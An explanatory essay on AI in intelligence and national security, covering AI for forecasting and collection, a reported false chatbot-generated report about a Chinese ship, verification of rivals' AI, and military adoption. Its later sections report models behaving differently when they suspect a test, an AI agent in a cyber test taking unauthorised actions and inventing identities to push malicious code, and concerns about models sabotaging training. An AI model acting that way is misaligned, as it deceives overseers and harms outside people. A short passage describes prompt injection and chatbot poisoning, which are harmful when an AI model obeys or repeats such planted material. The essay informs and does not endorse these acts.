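A government can learn a lot about a rival and still misread it. In early October 1973 Israel could see Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering near its lines, but its military intelligence service took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise and judged war unlikely almost until the attack began. *AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who writes in the CIA's journal under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as two jobs that leaders delegate, sensing the world and making sense of it. So far AI has clearly helped with sensing, but its effect on making sense of the world is much less certain.

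### From collection to warning

AI has made it cheaper to collect intelligence, including for states and groups with small budgets. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was building software with Claude to track the US Navy from public information (Schuler, 2026). The user had gathered transponder codes for ships and aircraft, searches for commercial satellite images and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. The Chinese company MizarVision advertises similar work on a larger scale. It says it located American weapons in the Middle East before the Iran war and can follow American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the company does not disclose its data sources and has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

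Intelligence agencies used AI for translation well before they had chatbots. Fortune (2024) reports that the CIA used narrower systems to translate and to alert analysts at night when something important seemed to be happening. General-purpose models can also summarise what they translate and answer questions about it. If an agency intercepts 10,000 hours of speech a day and its linguists can listen to 500, AI can roughly translate the other 9,500. Linguists can then check a sample to estimate how often the translations are wrong.

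The next step is to combine information from different sources. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the Pentagon has agreed to put models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft on its classified networks, partly to "elevate situational understanding". Lyngaas reports, citing several unnamed sources, that Claude and other tools sifted satellite images and intercepted signals to suggest targets during the Iran war (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). China has similar ambitions. RAND (2026) finds that its armed forces are concentrating on using AI in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

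The speed of this work makes it hard to check. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and software generated hundreds of the coordinates, according to Air Force Times. If one person needed an hour to check each target, 42 people would have had to work round the clock to keep up.

An American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab during this campaign and killed more than 150 people. Sources told CNN that the coordinates came from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign who said people were at fault. This is plausible, since outdated records could have misled a human planner just as easily,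 but faster targeting leaves less time to discover that a record is outdated.

An AI's judgements are harder to check than its translations. In January 2025 The New York Times described a CIA chatbot that imitates foreign leaders so that analysts can practise questioning them. An analyst can compare a translation with the original, but can't easily find out whether the real leader would have given the same answer as the chatbot. Such a tool is therefore more useful for suggesting possibilities than for choosing between them.

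The most ambitious hope for AI in warning is that it will predict what a rival is about to do. Anshu Roy, the chief executive of the AI company Rhombus Power, believes this will probably be one of the biggest changes in national security, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune republished. His company sells a system that draws on more than 5,000 streams of data in 250 languages, so forecasting contests are a better guide than his opinion to how well AI can predict events.

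### How well AI forecasts world events

In ForecastBench, a test run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, models and people answer questions about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. About half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and cover subjects such as elections and wars. The rest come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, temperatures and the number of violent incidents in a country.

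The test uses the Brier score, which measures how far forecasts are from what happened:

*Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²*

The Brier score measures a forecaster's accuracy as the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The gap is roughly that between a well-calibrated forecaster who is 91% sure of every answer and one who is 89% sure.

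The institute calculated that, if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, though any time from December 2025 to January 2028 was plausible. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of human entrants. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI could already forecast world events about as accurately as experts. This slightly overstated AI's accuracy if the experts were superforecasters, but the best models are now much stronger than GPT-4.5 and may well have caught up.

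An AI that could match superforecasters would be very useful to a government. A ministry could ask for thousands of forecasts every morning, on grain prices, coalition votes or border clashes, and learn within months how far to trust them.

### Why a good average may not mean good warning

An average score is very little use for judging how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Suppose a country launches one surprise attack in 1,000 weeks. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of attack every week gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.001 but never gives a warning. Another forecaster says 50% in the week of the attack, 10% in 20 other weeks and 0% in the rest. That forecaster is far more useful, but their score of 0.00045 is only 0.00055 better, which is less than a thirtieth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

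Testing AI on such events would also take too long. If surprise attacks on this scale happened once every five years, researchers would need a century to collect 20 of them. They could test a model on past wars instead, but its training data probably includes accounts of how those wars began.

Most forecasting questions also have no opponent trying to make the forecaster wrong. Egypt mobilised its forces repeatedly in 1973 before it attacked Israel in October, and each earlier time the analysts who predicted peace were right. A model that learned only from that record would have wrongly concluded, as the Israeli analysts did, that another mobilisation did not mean war. It might still have done better than they did if it had given more weight to other signs, such as the sudden departure of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria. No forecasting contest has shown that AI can reliably do this.

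### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military. On 18 September, CNN reported that this was false and that the mistake had come from a chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

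An analyst in US Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the mistake look like conventional analysis.

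The military then prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the evidence and discovered that AI had helped produce the report. They found the mistake and called off the operation.

CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, not all of whom confirmed every detail. The table uses CNN's wording as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

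| Detail | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, including one of those who described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying and did not say where it was going. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for independent investigations of the incident and of the Minab strike, but their letter relied on the same press reports (IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026)). The basic story is fairly well supported, since four people described the planned interception,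 but the claim that the incident almost started a war is one person's opinion.

An earlier case gives reason to doubt that opinion. In 1993 American officials accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no war. The case also shows that intelligence services could make this kind of mistake without AI. But both governments had weeks to negotiate before the search, and a surprise boarding by armed troops during a war would have been much more dangerous.

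People also introduced errors as they retold CNN's story. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* wrongly credits the analyst who wrote the false report with discovering the problem. Readers can correct that mistake by going back to CNN's story, but an officer can check an intelligence report this way only if the report identifies the original evidence and explains what AI added.

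The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching them. Some agencies have introduced their own safeguards. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the American agency that analyses satellite images, said it had begun to send out some reports that no person had touched, labelled as the work of AI. With such a label, commanders would have known that the report on the Chinese ship needed a closer look.

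### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Even a very accurate tool will mostly raise false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and a tool gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether or not a ship is carrying them. Among 10,000 ships, it will probably flag the one with the components. It will also flag 1% of the other 9,999, or about 100 ships, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be true.

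A commander who hears that the tool is "99% accurate" may think there is a 99% chance that the ship is carrying nuclear components, when the real chance is about 1%.

Further checks can make an alarm much more convincing. The odds that a flagged ship is guilty are

*odds after a check = odds before it × (chance of an alarm if guilty ÷ chance of an alarm if innocent)*

Here each positive check multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. The table starts from odds of 1 to 9,999 and assumes the checks are independent.

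| Positive checks | Chance that the ship is guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One | 1% |
| Two | 49% |
| Three | 99% |

A second check helps only if it brings new evidence. Someone could inspect the cargo in port, for example, or ask a source at the company that shipped it. When the analyst used AI again to format the report, the finding looked more official but was no more likely to be true.

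The starting odds also matter. Analysts do not usually choose ships at random, and this one may already have looked suspicious. If one in 100 ships of its kind carried such parts, a single alarm would raise the chance that this ship did to 50%. That would be a good reason to investigate, but not to send armed troops onto a Chinese ship.

AI can make the problem worse by letting an agency check far more ships. An agency that could once check 100 ships a month would expect one false alarm from a tool like this. If AI let it check 10,000, it would expect about 100. It would also be more likely to find a real shipment, but only if it had enough people to investigate the alarms.

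### Models that agree too easily

An analyst who already suspects a ship may ask a chatbot whether its cargo could be part of a nuclear programme. The answer is yes for a lot of industrial cargo. Vacuum pumps, strong steel and carbon fibre all have nuclear uses, but most buyers want them for something else. The risk is that the model will develop the analyst's theory instead of offering the ordinary explanation. CNN's account does not establish whether this happened with the Chinese ship.

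Princeton research on "sycophantic" AI, which tends to agree with its users, suggests that the danger is real, as described in Defense One (2026). People in the experiment tried to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot tended to give them examples that fitted their first guess, so they became more confident without getting closer to the truth. People who received a fair sample of examples discovered the rule about five times as often.

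Researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models gradually spend less time checking the answers, and may follow an answer even when they know it is wrong. Relying on AI may also discourage experienced analysts from pursuing hunches, which can help them recognise rare exceptions. The Wharton experiments did not involve intelligence officers, who are trained to question evidence. But officers in a wartime headquarters also have much less time than the volunteers did.

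An analyst could get a better answer by asking a model what the cargo most likely is, without mentioning nuclear weapons, and then asking a second model to argue against the first answer. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but it can't replace new evidence, because both models may make the same mistake.

### Planted evidence

A rival can also try to mislead the model. One method is prompt injection, or hiding instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a web page might contain white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to leave a certain company out of its summary. An analyst who sees only the summary may not notice the omission. In *When the Source Attacks Back*, Dekens (2026) warns investigators who work with public sources to expect such attacks.

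Another method is to flood the internet with false stories and wait for models to repeat them. A pro-Russian network called Pravda published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found a much lower rate, about 5%, and concluded that chatbots mainly cited the network when they could find little else on a subject. This finding is less reassuring for intelligence work than for questions about famous events, because an analyst may be asking about a small shipping company that almost nobody has written about.

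Fabricated pictures and recordings are a third method. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly exposed it. AI can now produce much better fakes, but a large state can often check them against its own satellites and intercepts. A small state with no satellites is easier to fool. Good fakes also make it easier for a government to dismiss a genuine recording it doesn't want to believe.

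The most dangerous deception would probably combine several kinds of evidence. In 1943 British intelligence spent months preparing to put forged letters on a corpse and let it wash ashore in Spain, to convince Germany that the Allies would invade Greece instead of Sicily. With AI, a deceiver could quickly produce a false cargo document, matching emails and a photograph of the crates. An analyst might treat these as three independent checks and conclude from the table above that the ship was 99% likely to be guilty. If one rival made all three, they should count as one check at most, and possibly as none.

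AI can also help uncover such schemes. It can search thousands of documents for repeated phrases, or detect that a ship's reported position does not match a satellite image. The deceiver doesn't know everything the other side can check, and one contradiction may expose the fraud. Governments with many separate ways of collecting information should therefore gain the most from AI, while those that depend largely on public data will be easier to deceive.

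### When does better awareness keep the peace?

Whether a truer picture of the world would make war less likely depends partly on what a government believed before. Imagine a state that will attack only if it is at least 80% sure of a quick victory. It puts its chances at 50%, so it stays at peace. It then uses AI to learn exactly how strong its rival is. If its original estimate was well calibrated, there is a 50% chance it learns that it would win quickly and attacks, so better information has raised the risk of war from zero to 50%.

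If the state started out 85% sure of victory, it would have attacked anyway, so the same information lowers the risk of war from 100% to 85%. If it was overconfident and would win only 30% of the time, the risk falls to 30%. Better awareness therefore tends to restrain states that overestimate their chances, but can tempt cautious ones to strike.

Russia appears to have been overconfident when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its leaders seem to have expected Kyiv to fall within days, and a more accurate view of Ukraine's army might have stopped them if they had believed it. But a leader whose advisers are afraid to bring bad news may also prefer an AI system that agrees with him.

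Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 is closer to the cautious case. Israeli leaders had considered such an attack for years. By 2025 their intelligence services knew where many of Iran's senior commanders and nuclear scientists lived, and Israel killed a number of them in the first hours. Other things had changed too. Iran's air defences were weaker, for example, and so was its ally Hezbollah. Still, detailed knowledge made the attack more likely to succeed, and so more attractive.

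Awareness is more likely to steady relations when both sides have it. After the 1973 war, Egypt and Israel agreed to let American civilians watch two mountain passes in the Sinai desert that either army would have to cross to attack. From 1976 the Americans used ground sensors and watch stations, and reported what they found to both governments. Neither side could easily prepare an attack there in secret, and each was less likely to mistake an ordinary patrol for an invasion. AI could make such monitoring cheaper and extend it to much longer borders, provided both governments trusted the system and could inspect the evidence behind its warnings.

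## Can a state see what AI its rivals have, or its own companies?

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. The Soviet Union had secretly tested its first atomic bomb five days earlier. The CIA had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but chemists who analysed the dust showed within weeks that the Soviets already had one. A discovery inside a data centre leaves no such trace. If a laboratory trained a model that could break a rival country's codes, the rival might not find out until someone used it.

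### What outsiders can see

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Outsiders can still count some of what AI needs, but each count leaves something important unknown.

| What outsiders can see | What they can infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of data centres | Roughly how much capacity will open in the next year or two | Who will use it, and for what |
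| Power use and cooling | Roughly how many chips are running | Whether they are training a model or serving customers |
| Chip purchases | Most of a country's computing power | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| Hiring and publications | Which problems a developer cares about | Algorithms and the results of secret work |
| Released models | The least that the developer can do | How much better its unreleased models are |

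Power use shows why capacity is easier to judge than ability. A site that draws 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the site could complete a very large training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 29 days. It could instead spend those 29 days answering customers' questions. Someone with access to the local grid might be able to tell the difference, because chips in a training run tend to pause together, while customer demand follows the working day. But a developer can smooth out its power use with batteries or dummy calculations.

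Better algorithms are harder to detect than chips. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every six months, an analyst who knows exactly how many chips a rival has, but thinks its algorithms are a year older than they are, will underestimate the rival's effective computing power by a factor of four.

Intelligence services therefore have to look for combinations of signs. If a developer buys more chips and soon afterwards stops publishing, moves staff to a guarded site and limits customers' use of its models, it may have found something it wants to pursue in private. It may instead be recovering from a cyberattack or waiting for a delivery of memory chips.

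### How misjudging a rival does harm

In August 1958 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. The estimate was based on what Soviet factories could build, not what they were building. By September 1961 it had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the "missile gap", and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of the gap was one reason, because it made a smaller force harder to justify politically.

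A state that estimates a rival's AI from its chips could go wrong in the same way. Suppose two states each use 10% of their chips for weapons research. Neither can see how the other uses its chips, so each cautiously assumes 50%. If both then raise their share to 50% to keep up, both estimates become true.

In January 2025 many Americans made the opposite mistake. China's DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time. Investors had not expected this from China, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then a record one-day loss for a company. DeepSeek had already released a preview of R1 in November and V3, the model it was built on, in December, but few people outside the field had taken them seriously.

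Satellites would have been little help in detecting the training of DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek said it trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which would draw only about 3 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each, less than many ordinary data centres use. Some commentators then overestimated DeepSeek by treating its figure of $5.6 million for V3's final training run as the cost of the whole project, although the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

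A government that underestimates a rival may put off replacing its codes or protecting its forces until it is too late. One that overestimates a rival may cut safety testing to keep up or even consider a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues add that two states could judge the balance of power differently and go to war, each expecting to win. One might not know, for instance, that the other had already broken into its networks.

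### How governments learn about models at home

A government can find out much more about companies on its own territory than about rival states, but it depends heavily on those companies' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests models before and after release and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its models at several stages of development, along with internal security information.

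A company can also withdraw this access. Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026. The decision caused concern inside the British government, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The gap was short, because AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release. But a foreign government that relies on an American company's goodwill could lose the ability to test a model just when it most needs to understand it.

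The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), previously called CAISI. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). In August the government finalised a voluntary framework for companies to share previews of powerful models before release (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). A month later the government still had not published the framework (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

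The centre is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House has asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). This could get urgent findings to the president faster, but without published research, outsiders can't tell whether political pressure has changed them.

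Companies may soon pay for more checks themselves. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

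### Models that run before anyone outside tests them

Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. For example, the OpenAI system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was internal. A government that tests only the models companies are about to sell will therefore have outdated information about what those companies can do.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that late testing also misses some of the worst risks. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or sabotage its successor's training. Testing the final version could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work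 inside the laboratories with the same access as employees. It hopes to provide such evaluators itself, so it stands to gain from the idea, but its point about timing is sound. The evaluators would also know many secrets, making them attractive targets for foreign spies.

### Models that suspect a test

Early access is less useful if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.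 The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't measure how fast suspicion has grown.

A model that considers whether it is being tested does not always change its behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that awareness of a test seemed to shape one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

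For example, suppose a model takes a dangerous action 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see dangerous actions in about 1.4% of them. If it suspects a test only 20% of the time in ordinary use, it will take dangerous actions 8.2% of the time there, about six times the rate in testing.

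Testers can also try to follow what a model is doing by reading its reasoning and checking its actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with real internet access and its usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Ticong reports that one agent in AISI's tests tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI no longer gives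 models internet access by default in its cyber tests, which makes the tests safer but may help a model recognise them.

### Reporting rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. The law is therefore one of the few ways for officials to learn about models before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in other states and abroad.

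A dishonest developer could still leave a dangerous ability out of its reports or describe it vaguely, and officials would need technical experts to notice. Reporting rules are even less useful for checking on a rival state. California cannot demand reports from a military laboratory in China, and a Chinese reporting law could exempt the government's own projects.

### Verification built into chips

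In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each advanced AI chip. A tamper-resistant case would protect the chip and the processor. The processor could prove claims about what the chip had done or would do, for example that it had not been used in a training run above an agreed size. Ideally, it would do this without revealing the model. Companies already make some of the necessary security components, but a guarantee processor that rival governments would trust is still only a proposal.

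The device would be hard to trust because its designer might leave a secret way in. Many people suspect that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own processor and that the device could lock if the processors' outputs differed. This might raise the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both sides would still have to trust the case around the processors, or put one side's case inside the other's.

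Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If they sampled a share *p* of all devices, and a cheating state had tampered with *n* of them,

*chance that the sample includes a tampered device = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The table uses Aarne and Petrie's example of testing one device in a thousand.

| Tampered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
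|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Sampling would therefore work well against a state that needed thousands of tampered chips to train a large model in secret, but it would be almost useless against one that wanted to smuggle a finished model out of the system, since a single tampered device might be enough. The testers would also have to recognise the tampering. If they missed it half the time, their chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices would fall from 63% to 39%.

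The easiest way to cheat might be to use chips that have no guarantee processor. A state could make them in secret, stockpile older ones or build an unregistered data centre. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to search for violations. They accept that small amounts of computing power would escape, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models. One reason for caution is that DeepSeek says it trained V3 on about 2,000 chips. A state with five million chips would have that many if it hid one in every 2,400.

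### Inspections

Nuclear inspectors have been able to measure physical differences between weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable method can show whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods can't yet provide proof that all experts would accept.

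Inspectors in a data centre could count chips, read power meters and check how the machines are connected. They might also ask the developer to save copies of a model during training, then rerun a randomly chosen stretch of the training to check that the records are accurate. But this would expose valuable secrets, and it would not cover sites the inspectors didn't know about. The United States and China have not agreed to any such inspections. Even nuclear arms control is weakening, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

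AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate, and private companies build most of it. The same paper suggests it may be too early for binding limits on military AI and recommends starting with confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the United States promised the next exchange "by" November and China "in" November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree*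 (2026)).

The US and China agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But the sentence announcing the channel in each government's statement doesn't define an incident or oblige anyone to report one.

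A channel can still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June 1967, after Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes were flying towards the ship to help it, not to join the war. An American official could similarly explain that a model had broken into a Chinese network during a test that went wrong. But a channel only works if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

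The channel also does not reveal an AI programme that one side wants to hide. A government could use it to pass off a deliberate cyberattack as a runaway test, and the other side might have no way to check.

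## Can armed forces and governments adapt in time?

A state that understands AI and can buy the best models still has to change how its people work before it benefits. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it, not on the technology itself. He compared a military that can't assimilate AI to a person with a wired jaw, who can't eat however good the feast is.

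### Why inventing a technology isn't enough

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it.

| | Little organisational change | A lot of organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads quickly and widely | New or flexible organisations adopt it first |
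| Expensive | Spreads among rich states | Few states adopt it, so an early lead lasts |

He expects change to be hardest for old organisations that define their job narrowly and spend little on experiments.

The aircraft carrier fits this theory fairly well. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. That same year it put its naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, which cared more about bombers than ships, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939. The American and Japanese navies kept their own pilots and experimented heavily. In December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers and about 350 aircraft, while British carriers still relied on biplanes to drop torpedoes. Japan and the United States also had more reason to develop carriers, because they expected to fight across the Pacific, where carriers mattered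 most. Even so, British carrier biplanes put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto in 1940.

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a study of whole economies, argues that a general-purpose technology benefits the states that spread it through many industries, which may not be the ones that invent it. Spreading it takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States was weaker in science, but its colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who helped factories use machine tools to make goods such as sewing machines and bicycles. By one common estimate, American output per person was about 45% higher than Germany's in 1913.

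The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of land, coal and oil, so its engineers don't account for the whole gap. And Germany's lead in chemistry, including the Haber–Bosch process, mattered a great deal in the war that followed.

### What the theories predict for AI

Under Horowitz's theory, AI that helps people do their existing jobs should spread quickly, because it is cheap and nobody has to give up authority. The theory also implies that the United States would be slow to adopt AI that replaces much of a headquarters staff, even though the country can easily afford it, because such AI threatens careers and chains of command.

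Ding's theory implies an advantage for the United States, which has many engineers and software firms. But only 19.5% of American companies were using AI in May 2026, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026).

Ding has argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. Beijing's push to use AI throughout the economy could reduce that weakness. Segal considers the stable relationship between the Communist Party and technology firms one of China's competitive advantages. Generous and colleagues describe Chinese AI companies as already tightly integrated with the armed forces. The party can order commanders to adopt AI, but it may find it harder to let junior officers experiment and report failures, which Horowitz's theory suggests would help.

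An inventor's rivals can also profit from its technology. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track. The committees fear a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap network equipment the United States later paid billions of dollars to remove. By Ding's reasoning, though, American firms might gain more from a cheap Chinese model than its developer does.

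Middle powers such as Japan and India hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it, according to Segal. Ding's theory supports this hope. Horowitz's theory suggests that a small force with few traditions to protect could adapt faster than a large one, and Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024. But both theories apply only if a state can get the technology, and in June 2026 Washington showed that it can cut off foreign users. Segal adds that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the middle powers may never catch up. Ding's theory would then be a poor guide, because other states might not have decades to adopt the technology before the leader pulled away.

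### How widely the Pentagon uses AI

The Pentagon issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that makes speed a priority, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October review. In December 2025 it had opened GenAI.mil, a platform where staff can use commercial models for office work and other tasks. About 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI before the platform opened. By late September, 1.7 million had used the platform and about 500,000 used AI almost every day, officials said in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Staff had built 100,000 agents on it by the spring.

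These counts are rough. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week than had supposedly ever used the platform. Officials put the department's workforce at 3 million and Rogelberg puts it at 3.5 million, so 1.7 million users could be 57% or 49% of the workforce. On any of these figures, the platform has spread very fast, as Horowitz's theory would predict for a cheap tool that fits existing jobs.

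Reorganising units around AI is harder. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that is trying to make AI a permanent part of the Pentagon's work and has started to streamline tasks for the 82nd Airborne Division and other units. Computing power may limit this effort. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the department does not have enough and needs to match the size of each model to the job.

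Civilian agencies have adopted AI less evenly. Rogelberg reports that the US government listed more than 3,600 current or planned uses of AI in 2025, 70% more than the year before. But a Brookings study found that five large agencies accounted for more than half of the uses reported over three years. It attributed slow adoption at other agencies to staff shortages, fear of risk, problems with procurement and funding, and public distrust.

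### Has performance improved?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Another Pentagon official said his team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years.

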